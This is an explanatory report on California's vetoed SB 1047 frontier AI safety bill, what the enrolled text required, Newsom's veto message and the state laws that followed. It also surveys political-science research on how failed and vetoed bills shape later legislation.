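# Vetoed AI safety bills as drafts for later legislation: SB 1047 and its successors

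## SB 1047, its veto and the laws that followed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Within two years, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the same subject. Parts of these laws resemble SB 1047, such as the requirements that companies publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. Judging how much SB 1047 influenced them requires more than noting the resemblance; it also requires knowing what the final bill contained and what Newsom objected to.

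### How a bill becomes law, and what counts as a frontier model

A legislator, called the bill's author, introduces a California bill in the Senate or the Assembly. A "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes a bill or helps to write it, and then campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit. Committees in each house hear the bill, and their staff analyse the current text, so the analyses show how the bill changed. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote on it again. The final text that both houses pass is the enrolled bill. The governor may then sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it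 rarely tries.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition is too loose for a statute, and nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so state lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill also defines a large computing cluster, and the smallest one that qualifies, running at its full 10^20 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days.

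### From intent bill to enrolled bill

Senator Scott Wiener's first text on the subject was SB 294, unveiled in September 2023. It was an intent bill, which declares what the Legislature wants to do without yet containing the law that would do it. Such a bill cannot move through the ordinary process at that point in the year, but lawmakers use it to collect comments, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Under the proposal, companies training models above some computing threshold would test them for dangerous abilities and tell the state what they would do if they found any. A reviewing body would check the disclosures and run audits. Companies that failed to take precautions would face strong liability, and cloud providers would have to know who their largest customers were. The state would also build CalCompute, a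 public computing cluster for researchers.

SB 1047 was the second draft of an idea. The first draft, which never came to a vote, outlined nearly all of the bill. Wiener made that draft public so early because he thought the best way to get feedback was "to put legislative text in print".

He introduced the full bill on 7 February 2024. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard on 2 April centred on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to build a weapon of mass casualties. The developer certified its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not give that assurance had to put safeguards in place first, and could not train the model at all if an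 unreasonable risk remained.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption for developers who could vouch for their models in advance, so that every covered developer would have the full set of duties. Its staff defended the amended bill against critics, pointing out that it created no licensing regime and covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power.

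The largest changes came on 15 August, after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin described each of them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. They also removed the perjury penalty and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. A developer would no longer have to be in a position to vouch that its model posed no unreasonable risk, but would have to do what a reasonable person would have done in its place, which is the usual test in American accident law.

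The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine, even though amendments had made the bill milder.

| | April 2024 (Senate Judiciary Committee) | June 2024 (Assembly privacy committee) | Enrolled bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance on common benchmarks | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing cost | The same, plus a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models |
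| Overseer | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
| Developer's declaration | Certification, under penalty of perjury | Certification, under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report made public |
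| Safety protocol | Copy to the Division | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy made public; full copy to the Attorney General on request |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development cost, 30% for repeats | The same | Up to 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

Most of these changes narrowed the bill, meaning that a provision came to cover fewer actors or cases, demand less or carry a smaller penalty. Others made it stricter. The public would see safety protocols that earlier versions sent only to a regulator, and audits would start two years sooner, with binding state rules for the auditors. Calvin presented the August package as an answer to industry's concerns, and on the whole it was, but the audit clause was stricter for developers in September 2024 than it had been in June.

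What the later laws dropped from SB 1047 depends on which version of the bill they are compared with. Wiener removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division before the bill reached Newsom, so a comparison with the April text would wrongly attribute their loss to the veto. The version also affects the comparison of audit dates. An early version of SB 53, the law California enacted a year after the veto, required audits from 2030 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), four years later than the enrolled SB 1047 but only two years later than the June version.

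The enrolled bill is the best baseline for comparing later laws because it is the version that both houses passed and the governor vetoed. But drafters elsewhere could also read the earlier versions, which remained public, so it would be useful to know if a later law matched a clause that Wiener had dropped.

### What the enrolled bill required

The bill called a frontier model a "covered model" and defined it as one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would revise the two FLOP figures every year, while the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

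Every duty in the bill referred to a list of "critical harms". The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The second was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the third was conduct by a model acting with little human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The second and third counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The list also covered other harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled.

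Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics called the shutdown requirement a kill switch, but the definition covered only the training run and copies the developer controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded.

SB 1047 also required the developer to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol". SB 53 calls its equivalent a "frontier AI framework". This report uses "safety framework" for both, meaning a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms that might appear only after someone modified the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for a third party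 to check whether the company was following it. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance, and the company had to review the protocol every year.

Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it even internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Most of the rest of the bill concerned procedure and disclosure, but this clause could stop a product. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers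 of similarly powerful models.

SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. Independent audits can check whether a developer complies with the law or with its own safety framework. The bill required an audit of legal compliance, covering all the developer's duties under its main section. The auditor would have reported any failures and assessed the company's internal controls. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance that assessed the risk of the company's protocol being inadequate.

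SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It covered four kinds of incident: a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorised use of the model to cause a critical harm. The incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, so developers could have had to report it before any such harm occurred. Later laws call such an event a "critical safety incident", though each defines it differently.

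The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. An operator of a large cluster had to check the identity and payment details of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut off the customer's access. These requirements resemble the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

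SB 1047 would have let employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on catastrophic risk take their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and barred the company from stopping them or retaliating. The protection would have applied even if the dangerous model fell below the bill's threshold or the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

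Two new public bodies completed the scheme:

- The Board of Frontier Models would have nine members with no financial stake in the companies concerned. The governor would appoint five, among them experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety and one person each from industry and the open-source community. Legislative leaders would choose the other four. The state's regulations and guidance under the bill needed the board's approval.
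- A 14-member consortium would design CalCompute, preferably inside the University of California. This part would start only if the Legislature voted money for it.

SB 1047 gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could seek civil penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million of compute, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Cluster operators and auditors faced smaller fines, starting at $50,000.

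### The veto message

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's reach and the evidence behind it. He saw the central question as whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He added that it might also curtail innovation that serves the public good.

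Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed, and he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

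Newsom agreed with Wiener that regulation was needed. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", he wrote, and he called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the view that the state had no role in addressing national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence and science. He promised to work with the Legislature and outside experts on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

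Newsom's objection about size is accurate. The agency could change the FLOP threshold, but it could not extend the law to models that cost less than the fixed dollar amounts, so a cheap, dangerous model would have stayed outside the law whatever the state learned about it. The bill was more adaptable than his veto message suggests, because it provided for yearly revision of the thresholds and yearly guidance. Newsom also cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body then preparing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the expert work that should inform policy. The enrolled bill already required developers to consider the Institute's guidance and required the state to keep its audit rules consistent with it.

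The complaint about "basic functions" is harder to assess. The bill's duties applied to a covered model even if people used it mainly to draft emails. But those duties concerned mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and the bill set no standards for the quality of the emails.

In his veto message, the governor did not criticize the audits, the shutdown capability, the 72-hour reports, the whistleblower protections or CalCompute. He described the Board of Frontier Models without objecting to it. Anyone who wanted to try again could tell that he disliked the bill's scope and thought its evidence was thin, but had to guess which of its duties he would sign into law.

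### The laws that came after

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models. Legislators meanwhile moved ahead with new bills. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, described the first two, from California and New York, as a race that California won. In September 2026, two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

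- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, also by Wiener, which makes large developers disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours.
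- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813, on designating independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

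## How failed bills shape later law

Most bills fail. Members of the U.S. Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills between 2001 and 2015, and Nay (2016) found that only 2,513 became law. New York enacts a larger share, but the governor signed only 11 percent of the bills from the 2023–24 session, according to Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025). About half of New York's bills had no chance of becoming law because legislators introduced them in only one of the two houses.

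Bills usually fail early and with little notice. Before any floor vote, Congress selects the small share of bills that will get a committee's attention, a process political scientists call "winnowing." *Issues and Institutions* (Krutz 2005) treats winnowing as a case of bounded rationality. Legislators cannot study every bill, so their choices depend on cues, such as who the sponsor is, and on what else is competing for their time.

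Most research on failed bills concerns those that never left committee, so it applies imperfectly to SB 1047, which passed committee and floor votes in both houses before the governor vetoed it. Unlike most other failed bills, a vetoed bill can also serve as an opening offer in bargaining with the governor.

A failed bill can still influence the law in at least four ways. A legislator can reintroduce it. Its ideas can circulate until they are familiar enough to pass (incubation). Lawmakers can put its contents into another bill that becomes law (incorporation), which makes the failed bill a "hitchhiker". Legislators in another state can also take it up, which political scientists call policy diffusion. The same bill may influence the law in several of these ways at once.

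### Reintroduction

Civil Beat (2024) reported that a Hawaii proposal passed in 2023 after ten bills over ten years. David Tarnas, a state representative, complained that starting again each time was "terribly inefficient". A new bill can differ from the old one. Amy Perruso, who chaired the Hawaii House's higher education committee, wanted to revive a proposal for scholarships at four-year universities, and her office planned a new bill that took account of changes in the state's budget.

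The best figures on whether reintroducing a bill helps it succeed come from the U.S. House. *The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018) analysed 105,636 House bills from 1979 to 2015 and counted a bill as recycled if the same member had already introduced one with the same title. About one proposal in five was reintroduced at least once, and most of those were reintroduced only once. Fewer than 3,000 proposals appeared exactly three times.

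Recycled bills did worse in regressions that controlled for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the number of cosponsors, and other factors. With each further introduction, a bill's odds of getting out of committee were about 11 percent lower, its odds of passing the House about 16 percent lower, and its odds of becoming law about 21 percent lower. González-Aller concluded that bills tend to succeed the first time or struggle afterwards.

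Easy bills pass at the first attempt, leaving the contentious ones to be reintroduced, so we can't infer that reintroduction itself harms a bill. The same data support this explanation, since bills from more ideologically extreme members were more likely to return, as were bills on civil rights, labour and social welfare, where few bills pass anyway.

Searching by title also misses some returning bills. Lucille Roybal-Allard, a California congresswoman, spent years proposing job and financial protections for survivors of domestic abuse under three different titles, beginning with the Battered Women's Employment Protection Act. A title search would count these as three separate proposals. It would also miss any link between SB 1047 and SB 53, which have the same author but different titles.

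There seems to be no comparable count for state legislatures. A bill that has already passed both houses presumably has a better chance when reintroduced than one that never got a hearing, but the House figures cannot confirm this.

Legislators also choose which bills to bring back. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) used similarities in wording to trace reintroduced bills from 2003 to 2023. Members were more likely to revive a bill that had many cosponsors, especially if those cosponsors had signed on early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also made reintroduction more likely. SB 1047 had a lot of support and attention, so it was reasonable to expect some kind of successor, whatever the quality of its text.

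### Incubation and windows

The idea of incubation comes largely from the political scientist Nelson Polsby. His *Political Innovation in America* (1984) traced the origins of several major U.S. policies, including the Peace Corps and Medicare. The government adopted some soon after somebody thought of them. Others incubated, as people worked out the idea, argued about it and kept it in circulation for years before it could pass. For example, members of Congress were introducing bills for health insurance for older people in the 1950s, but Congress didn't enact Medicare until 1965.

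A failed bill can help develop a policy idea because someone has to write it as legal text. Supporters then have specific provisions to endorse, and opponents have to explain which ones they object to.

The Peace Corps shows how hard it is to prove that an earlier bill influenced a later law. Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced a bill to create one in June 1960, a few months before John F. Kennedy raised the idea in a campaign speech at the University of Michigan. In its review of Polsby's book, Kirkus Reviews said it seemed irrelevant whether an idea had been around before a politician took it up. It also said that Polsby focused on decision makers and so struggled to explain the antipoverty laws of the 1960s, which passed when no pressing problem seemed to require them.

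Like the earlier ideas the reviewer discusses, SB 1047 may look like the source of a later law even if that law would have passed without it. But Humphrey's bill could have mattered in ways that are hard to see from outside, such as by giving Kennedy's staff a workable plan.

John Kingdon's account, first published in 1984, deals more with timing. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have developed, and politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) puts elections, interest groups and changes in the public mood in the politics stream, and adds that smaller events, such as the appointment of a judge, can matter too. A policy gets onto the agenda when the streams meet in a brief "policy window". A crisis can open one, as can a "policy entrepreneur", someone who works in both policy and politics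 and pushes a particular solution.

Attention can shift in days, while a workable solution takes much longer to develop. Kingdon therefore gave a large role to "softening up", the slow process in which specialists revise an idea and get other people used to it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many windows for major change open and that most close before anyone can use them. Someone with a finished proposal has an advantage when a window opens, so on this account a vetoed bill could be valuable. Wiener looks like a policy entrepreneur, and putting SB 294 out for comment about five months before he introduced SB 1047 looks like softening up.

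Kingdon's terms are flexible enough to fit almost anything. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, warns that this flexibility makes the theory popular but also weakens it, because most scholars apply it superficially. Once a law has passed, a scholar can always find a window and say the law went through it. The theory is testable only if researchers decide beforehand what would count as softening up, such as opponents dropping objections they made to the earlier bill.

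Ideas can also incubate without a bill. The United States controls acid rain partly through tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, a provision that had broad support from both parties and the White House. A paper published by Ifri, a French research institute, credits this to environmental economists who spent years doing research and persuading policymakers. AI companies' voluntary safety policies may have contributed to the later state laws in the same way. If so, SB 1047 was one product of a longer process, and not everything that followed can be credited to the bill.

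Still, there is good reason to study the years before a law passes. *Study of policy development* argues that focusing on the dramatic moment of choice hides what happened before and after it. It cites Eric Patashnik's work on reforms such as airline deregulation, where the aftermath mattered as much as the enactment.

### Incorporation into another bill

In 1965 Abraham Ribicoff, then a junior U.S. senator, introduced a bill to strengthen federal car safety regulation. It had twelve cosponsors but made no progress in committee. Early the next year the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own traffic safety bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and steered it into law. Someone who tracked only the progress of bills would count Ribicoff's as a failure and miss its contribution to Magnuson's.

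In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson set out to correct that kind of record. As they explain in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they used methods similar to plagiarism detection to search two decades of lawmaking in Congress for bills that had become law as insertions in other bills. They counted a bill as one of these "hitchhikers" only if it was inserted whole and passed within the same two-year Congress.

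About half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers, inside other bills. When these are counted, twice as many members could claim at least one success. The sponsors of hitchhikers were also much more likely to be ordinary members or to belong to the minority party. The Center for Effective Lawmaking describes later research, covering the past 30 years, which found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

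An earlier study by the same group examined the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, in more detail. The Act began as a seven-page bill on mortgage help for military personnel, and the final law ran to 900 pages. The study compared each section of the law with each section of every bill that had failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of connections. Many were to Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the Act. One connection involved rules on nursing home transparency, which members of both parties had been working on for years.

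Legislators commonly build laws this way. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp report that 62 percent of the bills that became law in the 2009–10 Congress were longer at enactment than at introduction. Members are supposed to ask permission before borrowing a sitting colleague's idea.

SB 1047 does not fit the hitchhiker study's definition, because SB 53 passed in a later legislative session and did not contain the whole of the earlier bill. Casas Salleras and colleagues had not yet counted borrowing across Congresses or borrowing of parts of bills, and they expect both to be important. Their finding that half of successful bills are hitchhikers therefore shows that the ordinary count misses many successful bills, but it gives no rate for cases like SB 1047. California's constitution also limits each statute to a single subject, which makes it harder to add unrelated bills to a popular one.

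### Spread to other states

A failed bill can shape laws in other states, as happened with consumer privacy. The Washington Privacy Act failed repeatedly in Washington State, where legislators could not agree on how to enforce it. Virginia enacted a privacy law with the same general design in 2021, and other states then followed Virginia. Washington's bill had taken part of this design from European law, namely the basic division of companies into "controllers", which decide how to use personal data, and "processors", which handle it for them.

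Most research on policy diffusion, including research on failure, deals with enacted policies. In *Failures* (2016), Volden studied the welfare-to-work programmes that states ran from 1997 to 2002. When a policy failed in one state, for example by not getting recipients into work or not reducing poverty, another state with the same policy became much more likely to abandon it. The effect was stronger between ideologically similar states, and also when the second state had a more professional legislature (roughly, one with longer sessions and more staff). In the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, Volden goes further and says that only states with highly professional legislatures learn in this way.

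SB 1047 never took effect, so other states could not see whether its audits would work or whether companies would leave California. They could learn only political lessons, such as which provisions drew the most opposition and what a Democratic governor would refuse to sign.

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* examined nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. It argues that less professional legislatures copy more text from earlier adopters because they have less time and staff to write their own. California, New York and Illinois all have relatively professional legislatures, so they will probably rewrite what they borrow. If their laws share few sentences with SB 1047, that is only weak evidence that the bill did not influence them.

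### The selection problem

SB 1047 attracts interest as a draft because similar laws followed it, which makes it hard to generalise from. People remember failed bills with famous successors and forget the rest, so a sample of remembered bills will overstate how much failed bills influence later law.

Most laws could have a failed ancestor even if most failed bills have no descendants. The hitchhiker study illustrates the difference. In a typical Congress, members introduce about 10,000 bills, and about 300 become law on their own. If hitchhikers are half of all successes, there are about 300 of those too. They would then make up half of the successful bills but only about 3% of all bills introduced.

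*Strategic failure?*, a conference poster by the political scientist Amanda Jadidi d'Urso, compares the wording of more than 12,000 state immigration bills from 1990 to 2016. Language from failed bills did not often turn up in successful ones. The poster's best example of an exception is a pair of Kansas bills from 2015, one enacted and one withdrawn, that were 92 percent alike. But part of that overlap is existing Kansas law that both bills reprinted in order to amend it.

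The poster is some evidence that later bills rarely borrow text from failed ones, but it would miss a provision that a later drafter had reworded. It also groups vetoed bills with enacted ones as successful, so it would not have counted SB 1047 as a failed bill.

Political scientists who study how policies spread among states have measured a similar bias in their own field. A review of research on 23 policies found that an average of more than 29 states had adopted each one, so researchers had mostly studied widely adopted policies. To see whether this mattered, Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) studied interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that states can choose to join. They chose compacts because the unpopular ones remain on record. Of the 43 open to every state, 20 had ten members or fewer, and five had only one.

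Karch and colleagues ran the same analysis on all 43 compacts and on the 19 that at least 20 states had joined. In the popular group, the influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as large as in the full set, and the effect of a policy's complexity more than four times as large. The effect of the number of previous adopters, which they used as a measure of learning, was almost twice as large in the full set. The involvement of professional associations and similar organisations had a significant effect in the full set but no visible effect in the popular group. The researchers acknowledge that compacts are not ordinary laws. Still, anyone who looks only at the three states that enacted frontier AI laws may overrate the influence of one state on another and underrate the organisations that worked across all three.

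The remedy is to study cases where no similar bill followed. Henderson's *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning* found little agreement among scholars on how to define such cases. A state whose legislators studied SB 1047 and decided against a similar bill would surely count, but a state whose legislators never heard of it may not.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tracked 386 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. By 20 October, 39 percent of the bills on responsible governance had passed (44 of 114), compared with 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust, most of which were still pending. Richer and better-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. California is rich and produces many AI bills, so some of its failed bills would resemble later laws by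 chance. Other vetoed AI bills are a closer comparison group for SB 1047 than failed bills in general, because they also passed both houses.

### What each account predicts

If SB 1047 served as a draft, each account implies that certain evidence should appear in the later laws or the debates over them. In every case, that evidence could also have another cause.

| Account | What one should see if SB 1047 was a draft | What else could explain it |
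|---|---|---|
| Reintroduction | The same author returns with the same core duties, narrowed where the governor or industry objected | The subject was popular enough that he would have written a bill anyway |
| Winnowing (Krutz) | The successor clears its committees more easily than new proposals do | The author had gained influence, or AI had become a higher priority |
| Incubation (Polsby) | The same people return, and the later debate starts from points that the 2024 debate settled | Companies and researchers had developed the ideas separately |
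| Softening up and windows (Kingdon) | Former opponents drop their objections, and a full bill appears soon after an opening | Outside events made any bill on the subject easier to accept |
| Incorporation | Distinctive provisions reappear, in the same words or by the same mechanism | Both bills drew on a common source |
| Spread between states | New York or Illinois uses a provision that is in SB 1047 but not in SB 53 | Advocates carried the provision from state to state, or drafters arrived at it independently |

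The last two rows are the easiest to check because the texts are public, but they are also the strictest tests. Incubation could have happened even if the texts share no sentences, and the evidence would then have to come from what legislators, sponsors and opponents said and did.

How quickly a successor appeared can also suggest whether it was based on a vetoed bill. A bill as long and complex as SB 1047 takes months to draft and negotiate. If a detailed successor appeared within weeks of a political opening, its author was probably working from an existing text, and the vetoed bill would be the first one to check. A long gap would be weaker evidence, since a drafter with a year to work could have started from SB 1047 or from scratch.

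## What happens after a veto

Supporters of a vetoed bill already have a text that both houses have passed, and usually a written explanation of the executive's objections. They can try to override the veto, pass a revised bill, send back a similar one so that the executive loses votes by vetoing it again, or wait for someone else to take office. Wiener wrote a revised bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. This looks like bargaining, though political scientists disagree about how often vetoes are part of a real search for agreement.

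### Why legislatures pass bills that executives veto

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the main theories, which mostly concern presidents and Congress. The basic model puts all possible policies on a line. The legislature and the executive each have a favourite point and prefer outcomes closer to it. The legislature proposes a policy, which the executive can accept or refuse but not amend.

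If the legislature knows exactly what the executive wants, it passes the bill it likes best among those the executive prefers to no bill. The executive vetoes nothing, but the power to veto has still changed the bill, so an executive who seldom vetoes may have a lot of influence. As long as both sides know each other's preferences, the chance to try again after a veto doesn't change the legislature's offer, even if one side is more patient.

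In the political scientist Charles Cameron's model of "sequential veto bargaining", vetoes happen because the legislature has only a rough idea of what the executive will accept. It passes a bill that is ambitious but has a reasonable chance of a signature. The legislature learns from a veto that the executive is probably harder to please than it had hoped. It then passes a milder bill, unless the effort collapses first, for example because nobody could get more floor time for it.

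Cameron and McCarty give a numerical example. Multiplied by ten, its figures fit a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (strict regulation). The status quo is 0 and the legislature wants 10. The governor is either "wary" and prefers 2.5, or "open" and prefers 6, and the legislature doesn't know which.

A governor will sign any bill that is at least as close to their favourite point as the status quo is. The wary governor's favourite point is 2.5, which is equally far from the status quo at 0 and a bill at 5, so 5 is the strictest bill they will sign. The open governor's favourite point is 6, which is closer to 10 than to 0, so they would sign a bill at 10.

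If the legislature has only one chance, it can pass a bill at 5, which either type of governor will sign, or a bill at 10, which a wary governor will veto. The bill at 5 leaves the legislature 5 short of what it wants. The bill at 10 leaves it 10 short if the governor is wary and otherwise gets it everything. It should pass the bill at 10 if the chance of a wary governor is below one half.

With two chances, the legislature could try 10 and then, after a veto, 5. But the open governor would much rather have 5, which is 1 away from their favourite point, than 10, which is 4 away, and could get it by vetoing the strict bill and pretending to be wary. This is risky because the effort may collapse after the veto, leaving no law, which is 6 away. If the chance of collapse is *c*, vetoing leaves the open governor an average distance of (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × 6 = 1 + 5*c*. Signing is at least as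 good if 4 ≤ 1 + 5*c*, that is, if *c* is at least 0.6.

When that condition holds, only a wary governor vetoes, so after a veto the legislature knows that its next bill should be at 5. If *w* is the chance that the governor is wary, starting at 10 leaves the legislature *w* × (5 + 5*c*) short on average, compared with 5 for the safe bill. Starting at 10 is therefore worth trying if *w* is no more than 1 / (1 + *c*).

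If *c* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.5, the strict bill becomes law at once half the time. In 15 percent of cases, the governor vetoes it and signs the milder bill, and in the other 35 percent nothing passes. The legislature still prefers the strict bill to starting with 5, because the strict bill leaves it 4.25 short on average. The strict bill is a reasonable gamble, though it might look like a mistake to an outsider who saw only the cases where nothing passed.

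If the probability of collapse is below 0.6, the open governor also has a reason to veto, and the legislature can no longer tell from a veto which type it is facing. In versions of the model with many possible types of executive, some executives veto bills they prefer to no bill, hoping for a better offer. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

In the more recent *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner show that a proposer can sometimes do better by following a mild proposal with a stronger one. The first proposal is one that only a wary executive would accept. If the executive refuses it, the proposer learns that the executive is more open to change and can ask for more.

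An executive can also reduce the uncertainty early by threatening a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* compares two kinds of written threat from the Bush White House, leaving out spending bills. In 24 cases the White House wrote that the president himself would veto the bill. He vetoed seven of those bills and signed one, and the rest never reached him. In 94 cases it wrote only that his advisers would recommend a veto. He signed 16 of those bills and vetoed one. The weaker wording seems to have meant he was willing to negotiate.

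### What happened to vetoed federal bills

Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* covers the 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20 percent of very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. After a veto, Congress often revised important bills and passed them again. A veto was generally final for less important bills, which Cameron attributes to the difficulty of getting floor time twice.

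Congress usually made concessions when it repassed a vetoed bill. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of student notes on Cameron's book, puts the share of repassed bills with some concession at 80 percent, though the site doesn't guarantee the notes' accuracy. Legislative histories can be ambiguous about what counts as a concession, so Cameron (2000), in *Testing the Models*, also used roll-call votes. He estimated the point on a left–right scale that separated a bill's supporters from its opponents. If that point moved towards the president between the vetoed bill and its successor, the content had probably moved too. The votes confirmed that concessions were an important part of what happened after vetoes.

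The theory also predicts that bargaining will vary with a bill's importance. An important bill has powerful advocates who can bring it back, so a veto is less likely to kill it and its supporters can bargain harder. Compared with minor bills, important ones should be vetoed more often, return more often and with smaller concessions, and face a second veto more often.

Housing legislation in 1959 followed this pattern. President Eisenhower's budget director said that the president had never committed himself in advance, and Congress sent him as strong a bill as it could. Eisenhower vetoed it, then vetoed a scaled-back version. A third, smaller bill became law.

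### Bills sent to be vetoed

Legislators may instead want the veto. In *The Politics of Blame*, Groseclose and McCarty (2000) model Congress and the president bargaining in front of voters, who don't know how extreme the president is. Congress does know, so it can send a popular bill that a moderate president would sign and an extreme one would veto. Voters then learn from a veto that the president is extreme. Both sides might have preferred some other law to the status quo, but Congress gains more from the public dispute.

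The tactic works only if voters are unsure about the president. It is most attractive in election years and when voters think the president's views are closer to their own than they are. The model also predicts that vetoes lower a president's popularity. Groseclose and McCarty tested this on approval ratings from 1956 to 1992, and Cameron reports that major vetoes reduced approval when the other party controlled Congress. Minor vetoes and vetoes of bills from the president's own party did not.

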